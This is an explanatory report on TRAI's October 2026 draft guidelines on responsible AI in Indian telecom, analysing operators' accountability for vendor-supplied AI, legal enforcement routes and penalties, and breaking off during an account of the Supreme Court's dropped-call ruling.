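# Telecom operators' accountability for vendor-supplied AI under TRAI's draft guidelines of October 2026

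## The draft guidelines and the companies they cover

On 30 October 2026 the Telecom Regulatory Authority of India (TRAI) published draft guidelines on "Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence (AI)" in telecom networks and the services that run on them. The draft applies to operators, meaning companies with a licence or authorisation to run telecom networks or provide telecom services in India. Each operator would have to put its AI under a written policy, sort its systems by risk, check them before use and report serious failures to TRAI. It would also have to answer for what those systems do, including any it buys from vendors. Hindustan Times' *TRAI wants telcos to report serious AI failures to the regulator* (2026) says this would make the companies "directly answerable" for anything that goes wrong.

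A vendor is any outside supplier of AI to an operator, whether an equipment maker, a software company, a cloud provider, a model developer, or a contractor that runs part of the network for the operator. Indian operators deal with many kinds of vendors, so the duty would reach well beyond software they write themselves. The duty is still only a proposal and was not binding when TRAI published it.

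### The regulator, the department and the operators

Two public bodies oversee telecom companies in India. The Department of Telecommunications (DoT), in the Ministry of Communications, makes policy and grants the licences and authorisations that operators need. TRAI, a separate regulator that Parliament created in 1997, makes rules on matters such as tariffs, service quality and interconnection between companies' networks, and advises the DoT on licensing. TRAI's *What's New* page shows its regular work from within a few days of the AI draft, including amended regulations on interconnection and on consumer complaints, and assessments of mobile network quality in Leh and Adoni.

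The Cellular Operators Association of India (COAI) is a trade body that represents Airtel, Jio, Vodafone Idea and others, according to Outlook Business' *Why Telecom Operators See 'Unaddressed Concerns' in DPDP Rules* (2025). It calls TRAI "the regulator" and the DoT "the licensor", and in *COAI provides statement on TRAI's response to DoT's back reference* it complained that neither had addressed its concerns about calling and messaging apps. In a back reference, the DoT returns TRAI's recommendations for reconsideration, so TRAI's advice on licensing is not final. This division of roles matters for the AI draft because TRAI wrote it but the DoT grants the licences. How far TRAI could enforce the draft guidelines alone is a separate legal question.

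Reliance Jio, Bharti Airtel, Vodafone Idea and BSNL serve most of the market. BSNL is state-owned, and the other three are listed companies or belong to listed groups. *TRAI Proposes AI Guidelines for Telecom Operators* (Baburajan, 2026) names all four as facing the new duties.

The draft covers more than these four. Free Press Journal's *Human Oversight, Incident Reporting Mandatory* reports that it applies to entities licensed under the old Telegraph Act or its successor, the Telecommunications Act. EconoTimes' *India’s TRAI Proposes AI Rules for Applicable Authorized Telecom Entities* (2026) says it covers licensed service providers and entities authorised to establish, operate, maintain or expand networks, where they use AI or plan to. On that description, a company that only runs infrastructure and has no retail customers would seem to be covered. A vendor would not, unless it held an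 authorisation itself. Free Press Journal puts India's internet subscribers at 1.114 billion in June 2026.

### How the draft came about

TRAI's work on AI began on 6 June 2019, when the DoT asked it for recommendations on "Leveraging Artificial Intelligence and Big Data in Telecommunication Sector", a phrase from the national telecom policy of 2018. TRAI (2023) recalled this request in a letter to the Ministry of Communications on 20 July 2023. The recommendations took four years. The policy behind them was mainly about opportunity. In the accompanying press release, TRAI (2023) listed AI with 5G, cloud computing and the Internet of Things as a technology that would speed up a fourth industrial revolution.

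TRAI's recommendations were more cautious than that. TRAI wanted an independent statutory authority to oversee responsible AI in telecom and other sectors. Deloitte's *Recommendations on Leveraging Artificial Intelligence and Big Data in Telecommunication Sector* (2023) gives the authority's proposed short name, AIDAI, and notes that TRAI had looked at the European Union's AI Act and at policy papers from Britain, Singapore and elsewhere. TRAI also distinguished high-risk from low-risk uses of AI, as the 2026 draft does.

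The proposal then went to the government and made little further progress. TRAI's chairman, Anil Kumar Lahoti, told reporters that the recommendations were with the government and that the Ministry of Electronics and Information Technology (MeitY) had begun projects with research bodies on how to test AI for trustworthiness, according to Lokmat Times' *TRAI's AI recommendations under govt review; MeitY engages academia on trustworthy AI*. MeitY, which is separate from the ministry that houses the DoT, wrote the national framework on which TRAI now relies.

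That framework is the India AI Governance Guidelines. According to the law firm Khaitan & Co's *India AI Governance Guidelines* (2025), a high-level advisory group set up a sub-committee in 2023, and MeitY published the sub-committee's draft for comment in early 2025 and received more than 2,500 submissions. The final text applies to every sector. It sets out seven principles, or "sutras": trust; people first; innovation over restraint; fairness and equity; accountability; understandability by design; and safety, resilience and sustainability. It also makes recommendations under six pillars and includes an action plan and practical guidance for companies and regulators.

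MeitY's *India AI Governance Guidelines* (2025) also provides for new institutions, including an AI Governance Group, an expert committee on technology and policy, and an AI Safety Institute responsible for research, draft standards and safety testing. None of them is the independent statutory authority that TRAI had asked for. The document leaves each industry's regulators largely responsible for applying its principles to that industry, and TRAI set out to fill this gap for telecom.

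MeitY almost certainly published the national guidelines in November 2025, and the government then launched them formally at the India AI Impact Summit in New Delhi in February 2026. This would explain why sources date them differently. Khaitan & Co says MeitY issued them on 5 November 2025, while IANS's *TRAI releases draft guidelines on responsible use of AI in telecommunication networks* (2026), drawing on an official statement about the telecom draft, says the central government released them in February 2026. The government's press office, PIB, writes of the guidelines as "releasing in AI Impact Summit 2026" and describes the same seven sutras. Operators therefore had nearly a year to read the national text before TRAI published its telecom draft.

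The DoT's technical arm, the Telecommunications Engineering Centre, had also earlier drafted a standard for reporting AI incidents, starting with telecom and digital infrastructure. According to Digital Watch's *India unveils AI incident reporting guidelines for critical infrastructure*, a report under that standard would cover the AI application involved, the cause, the location, the affected sector and the severity of the harm. The centre wanted companies to learn from incidents without being punished for reporting them. TRAI's draft would make incident reporting one of an operator's duties to the regulator.

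During 2026 TRAI discussed AI with the industry in public several times before it published anything. On 21 January it held an event with Software Technology Parks of India, where operators, equipment makers, start-ups and researchers discussed real uses of AI and the difficulties of deploying it (TRAI, 2026). A month later, at a session of the AI Impact Summit, Lahoti called AI a foundational layer of future 6G networks and no longer an add-on. He warned that the scale of automated decisions made trust, transparency and accountability more pressing (Digital Watch, *Trusted Connections*, 2026).

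Lahoti previewed the draft most clearly on 14 September, at a COAI event. The Pioneer's *TRAI chief urges safeguards and oversight for telecom AI* (2026) reports that he asked operators and technology companies to carry out risk assessments, keep logs of decisions and test models before deployment, with human oversight for high-impact systems. As practical tests, he asked whether staff can quickly override a wrong decision and whether a service can carry on when the AI function it depends on stops working. He also warned against over-prescription, saying that regulation should look to outcomes and risks and "should not lock the ecosystem into one architecture". The draft, which followed about six weeks later, shares his focus on outcomes but is fairly detailed about the internal arrangements it would have operators set up.

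### What the draft would require

This account of the scheme rests on press reports and not on the draft's own text. The reports agree on the main duties:

- The operator's board, or an equivalent body, approves an AI policy. Free Press Journal lists its subjects as risk assessment, deployment approvals, data governance, human oversight and consumer grievances.
- The operator places every AI system in a high, medium or low risk tier. It weighs the system's importance to networks and services, its financial and operational effects, and what it could do to consumers.
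- A designated officer approves each system before use.
- The operator carries out validation, conformity and impact assessments before it deploys a system or modifies one.
- People oversee the systems and can step in, and the operator handles data securely and lawfully.
- A senior executive leads an AI Governance and Safety Committee inside the company.
- The operator records and investigates every AI incident, and reports those of critical or high severity to TRAI. Two further grades, moderate and low, stay off the list of mandatory reports.
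- Central databases hold the record of AI incidents and, separately, reports of AI-related harm to users and how they were resolved.

*TRAI proposes AI safety panels at telecom firms* (Kumar, 2026) illustrates the tiers with a system that manages network traffic, which could count as high-risk because a wrong decision might disrupt mobile service across an area, and a chatbot for routine customer queries, which may fall into a lower tier. The operator would initially decide which tier a system belongs in. TRAI's 2023 plan centred on a new public authority, whereas the 2026 draft leaves most of the judgement to the operator, and TRAI learns of the worst failures afterwards.

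The reports differ on some details. EconoTimes says operators would review the AI policy at least once each financial year, while Kumar says the committee would review the AI systems themselves that often. The draft may well require both, but the second is a much bigger job for a company with hundreds of models. EconoTimes also describes two central databases without making clear who would run them. Free Press Journal says the operators would keep them, and so does Jagran's *AI के सुरक्षित इस्तेमाल पर TRAI सख्त* (2026), a Hindi version of a PTI news agency report, though it mentions only one database. If each operator keeps its own, "central" presumably means central to the company. A single national register would let TRAI compare failures of the same vendor's product at Jio and at Airtel.

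Free Press Journal notes that TRAI has not yet defined the criteria for the four severity levels or set deadlines for reporting. An operator can therefore tell from the draft that it must report a "high" severity incident, but not what counts as one or how soon it must report. According to EconoTimes, the draft does not estimate the cost of compliance. None of the press accounts mentions terms that operators must include in their vendor contracts.

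### The timetable

TRAI gave stakeholders four weeks, until 27 November 2026, to send written comments. The draft sets no date for a final decision.

TRAI appears to have extended the consultation deadline. Its list of consultations shows an extension letter beside the AI draft and marks the consultation as open, but does not give the new closing date. An extension would not be unusual. The entry just below, a draft audit manual for broadcasting systems released on 9 October, has two extension letters. While the consultation is open, TRAI can still change the scheme, most obviously by defining the severity levels.

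COAI will probably raise objections similar to those it made when the government notified its data protection rules in November 2025. Outlook Business reported that the association objected then to unclear security standards and overlapping reporting requirements. TRAI's incident reports would add to any that data protection law already requires for the same event.

### How Indian operators obtain AI

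Operators already use AI across much of their business. Kumar lists network management, customer service, fraud detection, cybersecurity and congestion prediction. For instance, a model can forecast a surge of mobile data traffic in one area so that the operator can add capacity there, or detect failing equipment before customers notice. Free Press Journal reports that Jio and Airtel use AI to identify customers and prevent fraud. There is less evidence for Vodafone Idea and BSNL, because Baburajan mostly describes how AI could help with their network planning and fault detection, not systems already in service.

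Spam filtering is the best-documented use. According to Digital Watch's record of the February summit, Lahoti said that AI was blocking hundreds of millions of spam calls a day. In its response to draft TRAI rules on commercial calls and messages, COAI (2026) cited a letter of 27 March 2026 in which the industry had proposed an alternative way to control spam, using the AI detection systems that operators had already deployed. The operators were therefore asking TRAI to rely on these systems about seven months before it proposed to hold operators accountable for the results. Filters on this scale will sometimes flag legitimate callers, and Lahoti emphasised in a September speech that a false flag can cut off service or damage the reputation of a business that has done nothing wrong.

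The source of the operators' AI is harder to establish. According to Baburajan, the four operators work with network equipment makers, software developers, cloud providers and AI companies. Free Press Journal reports that Nokia and Ericsson, two of the largest makers of mobile network equipment, are building AI into their advanced networks. An operator that orders radio or core equipment may therefore acquire AI without intending to.

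Operators can also build their own AI with vendors' tools. Nokia and the chip company NVIDIA have introduced a platform for building AI agents, programs that carry out tasks across network operations with some independence. EconoTimes mentions the platform in its report on the draft but does not say that an Indian operator has bought it. An agent built this way would involve at least three companies. The operator's staff would write the instructions and connect the agent to the network, while Nokia and NVIDIA would supply the underlying technology. The draft's accountability clause covers such combined systems, as well as those an operator develops itself or obtains from a vendor.

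Start-ups may also supply operators with AI, and several attended TRAI's January event alongside the equipment makers. But press coverage of the draft does not identify any supply contract between an Indian operator and an AI vendor, or report the price of such contracts or how they divide responsibility for failures. Airtel is publicly known to use AI against fraud, but the coverage does not specify whether it built the model, bought it or rents it from a cloud provider. Under the draft, Airtel would be equally accountable to TRAI in all three cases.

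## What it means to be accountable for AI bought from a vendor

The draft covers outside suppliers' AI through its accountability clause. As EconoTimes paraphrases it, operators would "remain accountable for system outcomes" whether they developed the technology themselves, obtained it from a vendor or did some of each. So an operator could not satisfy TRAI just by naming the company that sold it the system. How much further the clause goes depends on a few words that reporters have paraphrased differently.

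### The wording of the clause

| Report | The operator would be | For | Which AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| EconoTimes | accountable | system outcomes | in-house, from a vendor, or both |
| Free Press Journal | accountable | AI-related outcomes | in-house or from third parties |
| Baburajan | accountable | outcomes | systems in the operator's operations, including vendors' systems |
| Kumar | responsible | outcomes | all systems the operator uses, including purchased ones |
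| Hindustan Times | directly answerable | anything that goes wrong | AI in networks and services, including AI from vendors |
| Jagran | *jawabdeh* (accountable or answerable) | benefits and risks | in-house or from third parties |

Three of the six paraphrases use "accountable" and four use "outcomes", so TRAI probably used both words. "Responsible" is looser because it can mean either having a job to do or being to blame. "Directly answerable" suggests that TRAI could go straight to the operator without first working out what the vendor did wrong. That is probably accurate, though "directly" may only be the newspaper's emphasis. None of the six uses "liable", and a customer who lost money could not safely rely on the clause to claim compensation.

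The choice between "outcomes" and "anything that goes wrong" matters in practice. A fraud-detection model could work exactly as its vendor specified but block migrant workers' SIM cards far more often than other people's, because migrant workers change address a lot. Nothing would have malfunctioned, but the pattern of blocking would still be an outcome. The operator would presumably have to answer for it, since biased results are among the risks that TRAI mentions, according to EconoTimes.

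An outcome also includes the effects of acting on a model's output. If a model recommends switching off a mobile cell overnight and an engineer agrees, the output is the recommendation and the outcome is a neighbourhood without a signal. The draft would have people oversee AI systems, so many outcomes will involve both a machine and a person. The operator would be accountable for the result whichever of them made the decision.

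Both EconoTimes and Free Press Journal also use the word "remain", which implies that an operator is already accountable for its network and services, and that buying AI does not change this. On that reading, the clause mainly stops operators from using the fact that a vendor supplied the AI as an excuse.

### Causing a failure, doing a task, answering and paying

A company can stand in four different relations to an AI failure, and the clause deals with only one of them.

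- A company causes a failure when something it does, or neglects to do, brings the failure about. Engineers can often establish this from logs and tests, and several companies may have contributed.
- A company is responsible for a task when a contract or an internal policy makes the task its job. It can hand the task to someone else.
- A company is accountable to a regulator when it must answer to the regulator for an outcome. Under the draft, that includes recording and investigating an AI incident and reporting it if it is serious. The company keeps this duty even when it hands over the task.
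- A company is liable when the law obliges it to pay for a loss or make it good. It owes that obligation to a particular party, and the obligation needs a legal basis such as a contract or a statute.

Telecom operators have no choice about using AI to filter spam. According to AZB & Partners' *TRAI Issues Direction on AI/ML-Based UCC Detection and Inter-Operator Data Sharing* (2026), TRAI issued a direction on 27 February 2026 requiring all access providers, the operators that connect customers' phones, to use AI systems to identify senders of unsolicited commercial communications.

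Suppose an operator buys its spam filter from a vendor under a contract that requires the vendor to test every update before installing it. One night the vendor skips the test and remotely installs a faulty update. When a clinic starts calling 300 patients the next morning to move their appointments, the filter wrongly identifies it as a spammer and blocks its outgoing calls until the afternoon. The staff reach everyone on another line, and the clinic loses no money.

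The vendor caused this failure, and testing the update was the vendor's task. The operator would still have to answer to TRAI, but it would owe the clinic no damages, because the clinic has no loss to recover. If the clinic had lost a day's fees, somebody might be liable, but the clause would not determine who. That would depend on the clinic's contract with the operator, any applicable consumer law, and whether the vendor had promised to cover the operator's losses.

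Lahoti seems to have had cases like this in mind when he said in a September speech, reported by The Pioneer, that automation should improve outcomes "without obscuring accountability". No employee of the operator decided to bar the clinic. Without a rule about who is accountable, the clinic could be sent back and forth for weeks between call centre staff unaware of the update and a software company that has never heard of the clinic.

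India's national AI guidelines, as published by PIB, call for both developers and deployers of AI (the organisations that put it to use) to stay "visible and accountable". Mondaq's *Why India's New AI Guidelines Matter to Every Business* explains that deployers answer for a system's real-world effects on individuals, which includes ensuring fair outcomes and providing an accessible way to complain. When a telecom operator buys AI, the operator is the deployer and the vendor is usually the developer. TRAI's draft places duties only on the deployer. The vendor is still accountable under the national guidelines, but the draft gives it no reporting duties.

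### Strict responsibility or a duty of care

Suppose an operator tests a vendor's traffic-management system for three months, gets the designated officer's approval and has engineers monitor it. A defect that no reasonable test would have found then cuts off mobile service across a district for two hours. Has the operator breached its duty?

An operator that takes proper care, but whose vendor-supplied AI still causes a bad outcome, has breached the clause if it imposes strict responsibility, because care is then no defence. It has not breached the clause if the clause imposes only a duty of care. Press accounts of the clause support both readings to some extent.

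The first argument for strict responsibility is the word "outcomes" in the accountability clause. The draft's other duties concern steps that an operator can complete, such as an assessment or an approval, whereas this clause concerns what happens afterwards. Kumar reports that it extends to all the AI systems an operator uses, and no report mentions an exception for operators that took every reasonable precaution. The clause would also seem redundant if diligence were enough to satisfy it, because an operator that neglects testing or human oversight would already be in breach of the duties to test and oversee.

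That argument is weaker than it seems, because even a duty of care would stop an operator from relying on the vendor's diligence in place of its own. The word "regardless" in Free Press Journal's version refers to where the technology came from, so it does not establish strict responsibility either. Under that wording, an operator could not defend itself by saying that it had bought the technology, but it could still argue that it had checked it properly.

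The best evidence for a duty of care comes from the national guidelines. According to the text from PIB, accountability should depend on the function a party performs, the risk of harm and the "due diligence conditions imposed". The telecom draft is meant to achieve "consistent and responsible implementation" of those guidelines, according to an official statement quoted by IANS. TRAI would therefore be departing from the guidelines if its draft gave diligence no weight. However, diligence is only one of the three factors, and the wording does not make it a complete defence.

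The rest of the scheme also fits a duty of care better than strict responsibility. Risk tiers help decide how much care a system needs, but under strict responsibility an operator would answer equally for a chatbot and a traffic-management system. The four severity grades imply that AI will sometimes fail even at companies that follow the rules. Jagran reports that operators would answer for the benefits of AI as well as its risks. Since a company cannot be at fault for a benefit, "answer for" must mean something like "give an account of", at least in that sentence.

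Strict responsibility would also discourage operators from reporting incidents. If every bad outcome were a breach, an operator would admit a breach each time it reported an incident to TRAI, so it would have a reason to grade a "high" incident as "moderate" and keep it in its own records instead of reporting it. TRAI also has legal reasons for caution, because in 2016 the Supreme Court struck down its rule requiring operators to compensate customers for dropped calls.

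The most plausible reading combines strict responsibility with a duty of care. The operator must always answer to TRAI for the outcome, whoever was at fault, but whether it has breached its duty depends on how carefully it chose, tested and supervised the system. The operator in the example would have to record the outage, explain it and show what it had changed, and could then use its test results in its defence. TRAI could remove the doubt with one sentence in the final text. If it does not, operators will probably assume strict responsibility when they negotiate with vendors and argue for a duty of care when they write to TRAI.

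### Which AI the clause covers

The title of the draft (TRAI, 2026) limits it to AI "in Telecommunication Networks and Provision of Telecommunication Services". That would cover a chatbot that answers customers' queries, but probably not an operator's payroll software. Within that scope, the clause applies to AI that an operator uses. Press accounts give no definition of "use" or "AI system", and most of the hard cases depend on how one of those terms is defined.

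Baburajan lists energy saving among the uses of AI in radio networks. An equipment maker might supply it as one of many software features in a base station, the radio equipment that connects phones to the network, to put a cell to sleep when traffic is low. The clause appears to cover this feature because it runs in the network, it came from a vendor, and a badly timed shutdown is an outcome. An operator that did not know about the feature would still be using it. If the operator kept it switched off, there would be no outcomes to answer for. It is less clear whether the "AI system" is the feature or the whole base station. The draft calls for assessments before an operator modifies a system, so if the system is the whole base station, every routine software release could require one.

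The clause should cover a cloud model even though the operator never has a copy of it and its software only exchanges requests and answers with the vendor's computers over an interface. If an operator's complaint-handling tool calls a cloud model and the model wrongly closes a thousand complaints, the operator has used AI in providing its service. Under the national guidelines, Mondaq counts businesses that build AI into their products through such interfaces as deployers. A vendor's lawyer might still argue that the operator has bought a service and has not deployed an AI system. There is also a practical difficulty, because the vendor could replace the model overnight and the operator can hardly assess a modification it doesn't know about.

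Some operators may have a vendor's staff run part of their network. The vendor's engineers might use the vendor's own AI to find faults and restart equipment, and the operator might never see the software. Kumar's wording refers to systems that operators use, so an operator could argue that the vendor is the user. Baburajan's wording refers to systems deployed in operators' operations, which fits this case easily. The clause probably covers this arrangement, because otherwise an operator that is accountable for a single program it buys could escape the duty by outsourcing a whole function. If the vendor held its own authorisation to operate or maintain networks, both companies might have to answer to TRAI. The arrangement also complicates human oversight, because the people best placed to step in would work for the vendor.

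Open-weight models are the easiest of these cases to classify. Anyone can download the trained parameters of such a model, and an operator might train one further on its own network logs to help engineers diagnose faults. The result is partly the operator's work and partly an outsider's. EconoTimes says explicitly that the clause extends to systems built through both approaches, so the operator would be a deployer and at least partly a developer. It may have no supply contract with the original developer, which may not know that the operator has the model. Without a contract, the operator has nobody else to turn to if the adapted model gives bad advice and an engineer takes down the wrong router.

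An operator may also get AI from another company in its own corporate group. Free Press Journal and Jagran both distinguish in-house technology from third-party technology, and a sister company's technology could count as either. The clause covers both, so the operator that holds the authorisation answers to TRAI in either case. The sister company does not, unless it has its own authorisation. But if the parent company chooses one fraud model for the whole group, the operator's board, which has to approve the AI policy, would be answerable for a system it may have had little freedom to refuse. If the sister company used the same model only to approve loans, that use would fall outside the draft.

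Accountability is harder to assign when a government department uses AI to score phone numbers for fraud risk and sends the scores to operators. The draft would not cover the department, because it is neither a licensed nor an authorised operator, although Mondaq treats government departments that use AI to detect fraud as accountable deployers under the national guidelines. The department is not a vendor in the ordinary sense, but it is a third party. If an operator can decide what to do with a score and suspends a number because the score is high, it has used the AI's output in providing its service and should have to answer for the suspension. If the government orders the operator to suspend every number above a certain score, the operator makes no decision, and it would be strange to hold it accountable for the result. The draft probably covers the first situation, and TRAI would need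 to clarify the second.

Operators already face a similar problem when they act on flags from each other's spam filters. Under the February direction, as AZB & Partners describe it, the operator that receives the traffic flags a suspected spammer and shares the flag within two hours with the operator that serves the sender. The sender's operator must then notify the sender, use customer identity records to find the sender's linked connections, and take regulatory action. If the flag is wrong, one company ran the AI and another acted against the customer. The clause seems to make the receiving operator accountable for its filter. It is unclear whether the sender's operator has also "used" that filter, but it would be hard to explain to a customer why the company that restricted the line was not accountable.

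A subscription to an AI assistant that comes with a mobile plan is probably outside the clause, because the operator sells the assistant or gives it away but does not use it to run the network or provide the connection. If the assistant gave a customer bad medical advice, for example, that would not be a fault in the data connection. Operators would want this reading. In a June 2026 submission on consumer complaints, COAI (2026) said that many complaints about service quality and user experience now come from devices, apps and third-party platforms, not just the telecom network. It asked for clearer rules on who is responsible, and pointed out that app makers and handset manufacturers do not have the same regulatory obligations as licensed operators.

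Whether the clause applies could depend on how an operator packages the assistant. If the operator branded the assistant as its own and let it change customers' plans or handle their complaints, the assistant would be part of the telecom service and the clause would apply. Even an ordinary bundle could create some work for the operator, because complaints of AI-related harm would go into a central database. A customer who got the assistant from a mobile operator will quite likely complain to that operator, and its staff would have to decide whether the complaint belongs in the database.

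## Whether the duty could be enforced, and against whom

If TRAI finalised the draft as guidelines and did nothing more, an operator that ignored them would probably face no penalty for that alone. TRAI could make much of the scheme binding by issuing it in another legal form, and the DoT could do so by changing the operators' licences. Both bodies have much weaker powers over vendors.

### Guidelines, directions, regulations and licence conditions

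TRAI's powers come from its founding statute, the TRAI Act. India Code's *The Telecom Regulatory Authority of India Act, 1997* (1997), the consolidated text as of 17 November 2025, contains no express power to issue guidelines. TRAI may, however, do whatever is necessary to carry out the Act, which is probably enough to let it publish them. Four kinds of document matter here:

- Guidelines set out what TRAI expects of operators. They have no legal force of their own.
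- A direction is an order to one or more service providers. TRAI can issue one only on certain matters, including compliance with licence terms, interconnection and quality of service. An operator has 30 days to appeal to the Telecom Disputes Settlement and Appellate Tribunal (TDSAT).
- A regulation is a general rule with the force of law. TRAI must keep it consistent with the Act and lay it before Parliament, which can change or annul it. Operators challenge regulations in a High Court.
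- A licence or authorisation condition is a term on which the government allows a company to operate. TRAI has the job of ensuring that operators comply with these conditions.

In *BSNL v. TRAI*, Justice G.S. Singhvi considered whether the TRAI Act prevails when a licence conflicts with it. In *Cellular Operators Association of India v. Telecom Regulatory Authority of India* (2016), Justice R.F. Nariman quoted that judgment's statement that TRAI's regulations must be consistent with the Act and the rules under it, and that there is "no other restriction" on its power to make them.

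A simpler route is for the DoT to change operators' licences. Under the licence terms that Nariman described, the government can do this at any time if it considers the change necessary in the public interest. Those terms already make the operator responsible for service quality and require it to keep records of faults and repairs, which the DoT or TRAI can ask to see. Requiring operators to record AI incidents would be a more specific version of the same duty.

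### The legal basis of the draft

Press accounts of the draft do not name any section of a law as its basis. The only ground IANS reports is consistent implementation of the national AI guidelines, which gives the draft no legal force because those guidelines are not a statute. The government can give TRAI policy directions under section 25 of the TRAI Act, but they would bind TRAI, not the operators.

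According to Free Press Journal, operators "would have to" report serious incidents in a prescribed format and timeframe, which is the wording of a binding rule. TRAI may intend to follow the guidelines with a direction, or it may expect operators to comply without one. Some of the duties would be much easier to make binding than others.

Incident reporting has the firmest basis. Under section 12 of the Act, TRAI can order any service provider in writing, at any time, to supply information or an explanation about its affairs. It could use this power after an AI failure even if it withdrew the draft. A standing duty to report every serious incident goes somewhat further than a single request, but TRAI could reasonably describe it as part of monitoring service quality.

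Rules on testing and human oversight also fit TRAI's quality-of-service function where the AI runs the network. If a traffic-management model can cut off a district, testing it helps protect the service. The fit is weaker for a model that checks customers' identities, although the statutory text on India Code gives consumer protection as the purpose of the quality standards.

The requirements for a board-approved policy and an AI Governance and Safety Committee are the hardest to justify. Operators could argue that Parliament gave TRAI power over the quality of their services, but not over how they organise their management. TRAI would reply that a committee is a way to maintain quality. The DoT could settle the argument by making the committee a licence condition.

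TRAI can already hold an operator to service standards when a vendor's software causes an outage. It would have more difficulty holding an operator accountable for an unfair pattern of SIM blocking that left every published quality measure unchanged, and would probably need a new regulation to do so.

### What a breach could cost

The table gives the maximum penalty for violating a TRAI direction, from Indian Kanoon's *Section 29 in The Telecom Regulatory Authority Of India Act, 1997* (1997), and for breaching an authorisation, from the Second Schedule to the Telecommunications Act 2023. Indian penalties are usually stated in lakh (100,000) and crore (10 million) rupees.

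| Breach | Law | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|
| First violation of a TRAI direction | TRAI Act | ₹1 lakh |
| Second or later violation | TRAI Act | ₹2 lakh |
| Continuing violation | TRAI Act | a further ₹2 lakh a day |
| Minor breach of an authorisation | Telecommunications Act | ₹1 lakh |
| Moderate breach | Telecommunications Act | ₹10 lakh |
| Major breach | Telecommunications Act | ₹1 crore |
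| Severe breach | Telecommunications Act | ₹5 crore |

An operator that defied a direction for a year would face daily fines totalling up to about ₹7.3 crore, which is small for a company with hundreds of millions of customers. TRAI also cannot impose the fines itself. Section 29 creates an offence, so TRAI has to take a complaint to a criminal court.

TRAI therefore also writes what it calls financial disincentives into its regulations and imposes them by its own order. Nariman recorded that in 2012 TRAI set these at up to ₹50,000 for each quality measure an operator missed and up to ₹1 lakh for repeated failures. In October 2015 it raised them to ₹1 lakh, ₹1.5 lakh and ₹2 lakh for successive failures. The scale in its 2024 quality-of-service regulations goes up to ₹10 lakh.

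The Telecommunications Act replaces licences with authorisations and creates a new procedure for breaches. An adjudicating officer appointed by the government holds an inquiry and can impose a penalty, order the company to remedy the breach, or recommend that the government suspend or revoke the authorisation. The factors the officer must consider include whether the breach was intentional or negligent and what the company did to limit the harm. An operator that had tested a vendor's system carefully could therefore expect a lower penalty even if the final guidelines imposed strict responsibility.

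The Act's penalty scale and the draft's severity grades both use the word "moderate", but the Act grades the breach, while the draft grades the harm from an AI incident. An operator that had met all its conditions would not be in breach even if it had a critical incident.

Sections 10 to 30 of the 2023 Act, which include the government's powers over equipment standards and network security, took effect on 26 June 2024. The government left the sections on authorisations and adjudication for later. India Code's text of November 2025 still defines a licensee as a company licensed under the Telegraph Act of 1885, which suggests that authorisations had not replaced licences by then.

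The draft covers both operators that hold an authorisation and those still on an old licence. The penalties for breaching an authorisation apply only once the government has brought the relevant sections into force and the operator holds an authorisation under them. For an operator still on an old licence, the DoT would use the licence's own penalty terms, which have allowed up to ₹50 crore for a breach in one service area.

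### Why the duty falls on operators and not vendors

Indian telecom law mostly regulates companies through the permission they need to operate. TRAI can issue directions only to service providers, which the TRAI Act defines as licensed companies, or the government when it provides a service itself. A software company that sells a fraud model to Airtel has no telecom licence, so TRAI cannot order it to correct the model. Section 29 punishes any "person" who violates a direction, but this wider term makes little difference to vendors because TRAI cannot issue directions to them.

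TRAI may be able to get documents from a vendor. Once it opens an inquiry into an operator's affairs, section 12(2) requires the operator's directors and officers, and anyone who has had business dealings with them, to produce relevant records. A vendor's account managers and engineers regularly deal with an operator's officers. The vendor could object that its dealings were with the company, but a company can only deal through people. On a natural reading, TRAI could ask the vendor of a failed spam filter for the filter's test results and update history.

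Demanding documents from the vendor would help TRAI find out what went wrong but would not let it order a repair. The sanction for refusing is also uncertain, because section 29 concerns directions and a demand for documents may not count as one. If the vendor were a foreign cloud provider with its records abroad, TRAI could probably get them faster by pressing the operator for them.

The DoT has more influence over equipment makers. Under section 19 of the Telecommunications Act, it can set standards for telecom equipment and require makers to show that their products meet them. The Act's definition of equipment includes integral software, so the DoT could set a standard for an energy-saving model inside a base station. A maker that failed certification could lose access to the Indian market. TRAI's role is advisory. It can inspect equipment in use on a network and recommend to the government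 which types operators should use.

Certification would be a poor response to a particular AI failure because it applies to a type of product, usually before sale, while many AI failures depend on how an operator configures a system or on the data it receives later. A language model running on a cloud provider's own servers is also hard to describe as telecom equipment. The rules on trusted sources stop operators from connecting some suppliers' equipment to their networks, but they are meant to protect national security, so the DoT could hardly use them against a vendor whose chatbot gave wrong answers.

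The practical way to enforce the duty against a vendor without its own authorisation is through the operator. TRAI or the DoT can require the operator to get something done, and the operator can require the vendor to do it if their contract allows. TDSAT would not normally hear a dispute between an operator and such a vendor, because it deals with disputes between the government and its licensees, between service providers, or between a service provider and a group of consumers. The operator would have to go to the ordinary courts or to arbitration.

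Any "person aggrieved" by a TRAI direction can appeal to TDSAT. If TRAI directed all operators to stop using a particular traffic-management model, the vendor that made it could probably appeal, even though TRAI could not have addressed the direction to the vendor.

### The Supreme Court's dropped-call ruling

Operators have defeated TRAI once over payments that did not depend on fault. On 16 October 2015 TRAI amended its consumer protection regulations to require mobile operators, from 1 January 2016, to credit the caller one rupee for each dropped call, up to three a day. Operators would also have to tell the caller about the credit within four hours or, for customers on monthly bills, show it on the next bill.

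TRAI described the rupee as "notional compensation" because the inconvenience of a dropped call varies from person to person. It defined a dropped call as one that connects and then ends early for a reason within the operator's network. But it provided for no inquiry into whether the operator was to blame.

Operators already had to keep dropped calls to a monthly average of no more than 2%. In a technical paper of 13 November 2015, TRAI found that only three of 12 licensees were missing that target, and it attributed 36.9% of dropped calls to consumers. Operators blamed much of the rest on local authorities that refused or removed mobile towers.

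The Delhi High Court upheld the rule on 29 February 2016. It accepted that the rupee was compensation, not a penalty, and saw no conflict with the 2% standard, which measured the whole network rather than an individual customer's experience. COAI and the operators appealed to the Supreme Court. Bar and Bench's *Supreme Court strikes call drop regulations* reports that they relied on Article 14 of the Constitution, which guarantees equality and protects against arbitrary rules, and challenged TRAI's power to make the regulation.

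According to Nariman, the operators argued that nothing in their licences allowed a penalty without fault. They also said that a company meeting the 2% standard would now have to pay for even a single dropped call, so TRAI had in effect replaced a 98% target with a 100% one.

The Attorney General, who appeared for TRAI, emphasised that the payments would be small, totalling about ₹280 crore a year against industry revenue of about ₹96,560 crore. He said that most beneficiaries would be prepaid customers who topped up by ₹10 at a time, and that the rule was an experiment TRAI could revisit after six months.

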